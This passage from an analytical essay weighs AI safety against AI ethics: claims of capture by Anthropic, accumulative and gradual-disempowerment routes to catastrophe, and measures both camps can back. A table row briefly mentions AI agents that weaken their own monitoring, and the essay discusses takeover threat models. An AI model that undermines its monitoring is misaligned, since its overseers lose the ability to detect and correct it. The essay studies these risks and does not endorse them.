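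This evidence counts against the idea that AI safety serves AI companies as a group. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower charge that AI safety serves Anthropic, because the same officials were attacking Anthropic. An industry can split into factions, one of which prefers regulation. AI investors raised money to defeat supporters of strict rules, which is as consistent with such a split as with an independent safety movement.

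### Capture, error or influence

People who disagree about these ties tend to argue about motives, which outsiders can't see. It is more useful to ask what would happen under each of three explanations. If people with ties to AI companies have been captured, those ties bend their judgement or keep them quiet. If they are sincerely mistaken, they are wrong about how much good they do. If they have useful influence, the risk from AI falls.

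| Event | Capture | Sincere error | Useful influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators propose a rule that would reduce risk but cost Anthropic far more than its rivals | Groups with money in Anthropic ask for a weaker rule | They support it | They support it |
| Employees leave and sell their shares | They become much more critical | Their views barely change | Their views barely change |
| Anthropic introduces a new safeguard | It advertises the safeguard without testing it properly | Tests show that it does little, or rivals ignore it | Rivals adopt it and serious incidents become rarer |
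| A model fails a test that Anthropic set in advance | Anthropic changes the test | Anthropic stops, with little effect on the race | Anthropic stops and others follow |

Real cases will be harder to interpret, because employees may criticize a company only after leaving, when they are free to speak, or may leave because they were already critical, as Coxon apparently was. Carlsmith's case could still provide some evidence. He published his estimate of the danger before he joined Anthropic, and he needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there. If his public estimate fell sharply over the next few years and he could not point to new evidence that explained the change, that would suggest capture. He acknowledges that a salary and shares could distort his views, and says he will try to stay financially comfortable with leaving.

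A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* observed that a warning may be more credible if it goes against the speaker's own finances, so an employee with shares who calls for a halt gives stronger evidence than one without. The same commenter thought that people outside the company would still put more trust in a speaker with no stake at all.

The hardest test for Anthropic would be having to choose between safety and its place at the frontier. Carlsmith thinks the company should perhaps at some point drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could make that promise easier to check by stating in advance which findings would make it stop, and by giving outside evaluators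 the final say on whether those findings had been reached.

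## Attempts to join present harms and catastrophic risk

Most people in this dispute assume that catastrophic risk competes for attention with discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Some researchers think the two sides are describing one problem, because present harms could build up into a catastrophe or make one more likely. If they are right, people who work on disinformation are also working on existential risk.

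### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one sudden event. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken societies' ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission makes much difference.

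Her main example is set in 2040 and goes roughly like this:

1. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fabricated evidence becomes so common that reasonable public debate is nearly impossible.
2. Governments, including democratic ones, use AI to watch their citizens. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
3. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Automated trading makes markets less stable.
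4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts set off a financial crash, followed by riots.
5. Disinformation has divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order fail.
6. States with crises at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but an attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for a healthy one too. A smaller crisis illustrates the mechanism better. Suppose a storm cuts off a region's electricity, and the situation gets out of control only if engineers can't restore power quickly, residents ignore official instructions, and neighbouring regions refuse to help. If each of these has an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of all three is

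0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose economic shocks have left the grid short of engineers, surveillance has made residents distrust officials, and disinformation has turned the regions against each other. If each chance has risen to 50%, the chance of all three is one in eight. A storm of the same strength is then 125 times as likely as before to get out of control.

Even that would be far from an existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies also recovered from the pandemic, which weakens her example.

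### Current AI as a risk factor

A few months before the release of ChatGPT, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They took the idea of a risk factor from Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might tempt them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

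Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI systems could be risk factors for catastrophe. The systems that choose what people see on social media help spread falsehoods about vaccines, which would weaken the response to a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and lead developers to neglect safety. On this account, the catastrophe comes from a virus, a war or a misaligned AI, so they don't have to explain how smaller harms alone could end civilisation.

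They drew a diagram of these connections in which tension between states increases five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance increases only one, the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They tentatively concluded that tension between states deserved more research, but called such comparisons speculative because the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is.

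The strength matters, because a risk factor adds

existing risk × proportional increase.

If the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century is one in 1,000, an AI arms race that raises it by half adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI itself is one in ten, as Ord estimates, and the same race raises it by 5%, that adds 0.5 points, ten times as much. Someone who accepts these figures can agree that current AI makes nuclear war more dangerous and still give most of their money to AI safety.

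### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without an AI takeover or a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, less of this money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. A state that could tax AI companies and automate its police would depend much less on its citizens, as some states that are funded by oil revenue already do.

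People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

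The argument that institutions serve people's interests because they need people's labour does not address whether present institutions are just, and a critical theorist would object to this. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people but did not serve those people's interests. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them, for example by striking. This objection improves the argument, because it identifies that ability as what AI could take away. It also gives AI safety researchers a reason to care about trade unions and protest, which critical theorists have long defended.

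*Whose Safety?* and other critiques focus on people who never had much influence, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that everyone will end up with little. Both concerns can lead to the same policies, but they start from different views of how well institutions work now.

### Whether the link is too loose

People who worry about a sudden AI takeover can object that almost any harm might contribute to an accumulative catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's theory gives a regulator with $1 million no way to decide whether to spend it on fighting deepfakes or protecting the power grid. She regards the theory's complexity as an advantage because it encourages regulators to watch for warning signs across many areas. But she admits that researchers still lack good ways to tell when disruptions become critical or to calculate how they combine.

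Gradual disempowerment has the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully proposes that losing influence becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights would not meet this criterion if the council could take back control. A state might if its officials no longer understood its laws, its police were machines, and no election or protest could change this.

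The individual and social forms of dependence are also easy to confuse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, notes that deferring to an AI system isn't necessarily a problem, but suggests a possible link to the larger danger. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values, but produce it faster or more cheaply than people working alone, competition could spread such work through the economy. That outcome would still be less permanent than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

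The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theories of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their scenarios, the harms reinforce one another and hardly anybody manages to push back. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, so the trend could slow, reverse or change direction. He also warns that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

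His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the future is much safer. People who organise can win better laws, but they can also start a conflict that weakens the institutions everyone relies on. Both theories would be easier to assess if their supporters said in advance what evidence would count against them. For instance, Kasirzadeh's theory would look weaker if countries that used AI heavily kept recovering from blackouts and bank failures as quickly as before.

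### Injustice that threatens nobody else

Critics of AI safety worry, conversely, that if officials take discrimination seriously only as a step towards collapse, they will ignore any discrimination that doesn't contribute to it. The health algorithm that gave Black patients less care than equally sick white patients probably did not make the end of civilisation more likely. Correcting it would therefore rank near the bottom of a list ordered by existential risk, however many patients the correction helped.

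Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications, and she chose harms that could affect whole systems. She reviews discrimination among other risks, but it appears only briefly in her 2040 scenario, as profiling by surveillance systems. Injustice can also make a society more stable. A government that uses AI to watch a small minority may face less unrest than one that leaves the minority free to protest, so a regulator who measured only resilience might count the surveillance as an improvement.

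*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It treats rights as limits that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh. It also describes a route to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with existential threats. The paper presents this as an additional reason to protect rights, but its case for protecting them does not depend on this argument.

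They call this route about as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI, and say that longtermists neglect it because its long causal chain is hard to model. They concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. A long chain can also deserve less weight because every link has to hold. If each of the three links here has a 30% chance of holding, the whole chain has a chance of under 3%.

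### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four approaches in papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how seriously it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines the concerns or methods of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The model classed most papers as disengaged from the other field.

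| Approach | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Exposes hidden assumptions and who has authority | Personal attacks and caricature |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total | Lets researchers concentrate on their own work | Leaves stereotypes unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Allows broad coalitions without settling every dispute | Problems that belong to both fields go unstudied |
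| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Joint work that leaves real disagreements in view | May weaken demands that deserve a fight |

For example, a conference that holds separate sessions on fairness and alignment lets the two groups of researchers coexist. It bridges the groups if they test the same model together and argue about what the results mean.

The numbers in the smaller categories are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was weak (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scoring.

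Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two communities on shared research problems, but don't claim that bridging is always best or that the communities should merge. Their results suggest that bridging papers mostly discuss values. About 30% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None deals with making models robust against attack, while 20% of disengaged papers do. This is a missed opportunity, because technical safeguards can conflict with privacy or, as toxicity filters do, with fairness. Training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of these.

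Confrontation can also be useful, because polite collaboration may leave out questions of power. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that confront AI safety discuss how to give public oversight real knowledge and authority, compared with one of the 21 that bridge the fields. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### AlgorithmWatch and MacAskill

AlgorithmWatch and MacAskill both published proposals in 2025 that accept part of the other side's case. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from very capable models, but they object to treating AGI as inevitable. They argue that governments that assume AGI is coming will ask how to align it and forget to ask whether anybody should build it. AlgorithmWatch would rather build institutions that can hold companies to account now and cope with whatever comes later. Its work includes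 methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, tests of the information chatbots give voters in German and Swiss elections, and investigations of data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

Loi and colleagues think that research on present risks and research on long-term risks could inform each other in theory. In practice, they say, genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists multiply small probabilities of extinction by endless future generations, because no present harm can outweigh the result. This objection applies to strong longtermists who accept no moral constraints, but not to people who fear that AI will kill those now alive or who think that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future. The 59 bridging papers are also modest evidence that dialogue is possible.

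In his memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges effective altruists to help make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well. He wants them to take up subjects that AI safety usually leaves out, including the risk that a few people will use AI to seize power, persuasion by AI, the preservation of democracy, gradual disempowerment, and AI character (the values and dispositions developers give their models). He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists, rising to 30% or more, should work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional ones, and that such causes should fill at least 30% of its teaching material.

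He admits that these fields can't yet take in many people, because they have few organisations or training programmes. Pay is another obstacle. By his estimate, a technical safety researcher can start on around $1 million a year including shares, while a public campaigner earns far less and receives more abuse.

Concentrated power is central to both proposals. AlgorithmWatch asks what companies and governments already do to workers, voters and neighbourhoods, while MacAskill worries more about AI-enabled coups. Both could be concerned about the same company. But the list in MacAskill's memo omits discrimination and exploited labour, and he would still choose causes by their scale and neglect, the method AlgorithmWatch distrusts. He therefore brings effective altruists closer to the subjects their critics care about, but he does not adopt the critics' reasons for caring about them.

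### AI and the movement's other commitments

Some effective altruists complain that AI is crowding out everything else they care about. Local groups have turned into AI safety groups or taken neutral names, and when 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AGI, it seemed to treat the comparison of causes as finished. These critics fear that people who spend years gaining influence over AI policy will forget what they wanted it for. They want AI safety workers to keep asking why their projects matter more than preventing children's deaths or ending factory farming.

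MacAskill shares some of this worry and writes that AI safety can seem to be "eating" the movement. His remedy may not reassure critics, because although he wants work on global health and farm animals to continue, at least half of the 16 areas on his illustrative list are about AI.

The crowding out is easier to see in careers and conversation than in funding, since Coefficient Giving's budgets for 2026 set aside similar amounts for GiveWell's recommendations and for AI.

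Some of the same members also think introductory AI safety courses spend too much time on discrimination and copyright, and that students may finish them without learning about existential risk. Broadening the field may therefore satisfy outside critics but make its founders feel that it has lost its purpose.

### Measures both sides can support

Campaigners face a similar choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people who fear extinction should join those who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. In a poll it cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that such a coalition could become an "omnicause" and drop existential risk when legislators start to bargain.

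Both sides can avoid some of this bargaining by supporting measures that address both kinds of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see audits and incident reporting as common ground that few papers build on. Whistleblower protections and liability rules could serve the same purpose.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find out whether a hiring system ranks Black applicants lower | Find out whether a model can break into networks | What auditors test and who appoints them |
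| Incident reporting | Reveal patterns of wrongful arrests or benefit refusals | Reveal agents that weaken their own monitoring | How serious an incident must be |
| Liability | Compensate people whom a system has injured | Make developers pay for dangerous shortcuts | Who pays when the harm exceeds a company's wealth |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect an employee who reports a biased system | Protect an employee who reports a failed safety test | Which disclosures the law covers |

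Whether these measures serve both sides depends on their details. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers, while Colorado has dropped impact assessments for systems that affect jobs and housing. A law could require both, but legislators who vote for "audits" without specifying what kind may get only one.

Auditors would also need better evidence than benchmark scores. Researchers in every discipline that Bo and colleagues studied wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, though they disagreed about which kinds of research on people to trust. Several technical researchers criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single number.

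Liability is a weak remedy for both individual and catastrophic harms, but for different reasons. A job applicant who never learns why a system rejected her can't sue, so she needs audits and disclosure first. For catastrophic harms, suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap for large accidents. It would be useless for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, so people who fear that outcome also want rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

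The sharpest remaining disagreement is about who should control powerful models. Anyone can download and run "open-weight" models. Many safety researchers fear that criminals will misuse these models, which nobody can recall once they are public. Many ethics researchers fear that everyone will depend on a few companies and have to accept their decisions. Developers could compromise by releasing models in stages, to more people as testing continues, but somebody would still have to decide who gets access first.

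Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. A country could have both, but an authority strong enough to stop any company from building a dangerous model could also favour its allies or use the technology itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of shifted burden. People who fear a sudden AI takeover may accept the risk of such abuse more readily than people who already have reason to fear the state.
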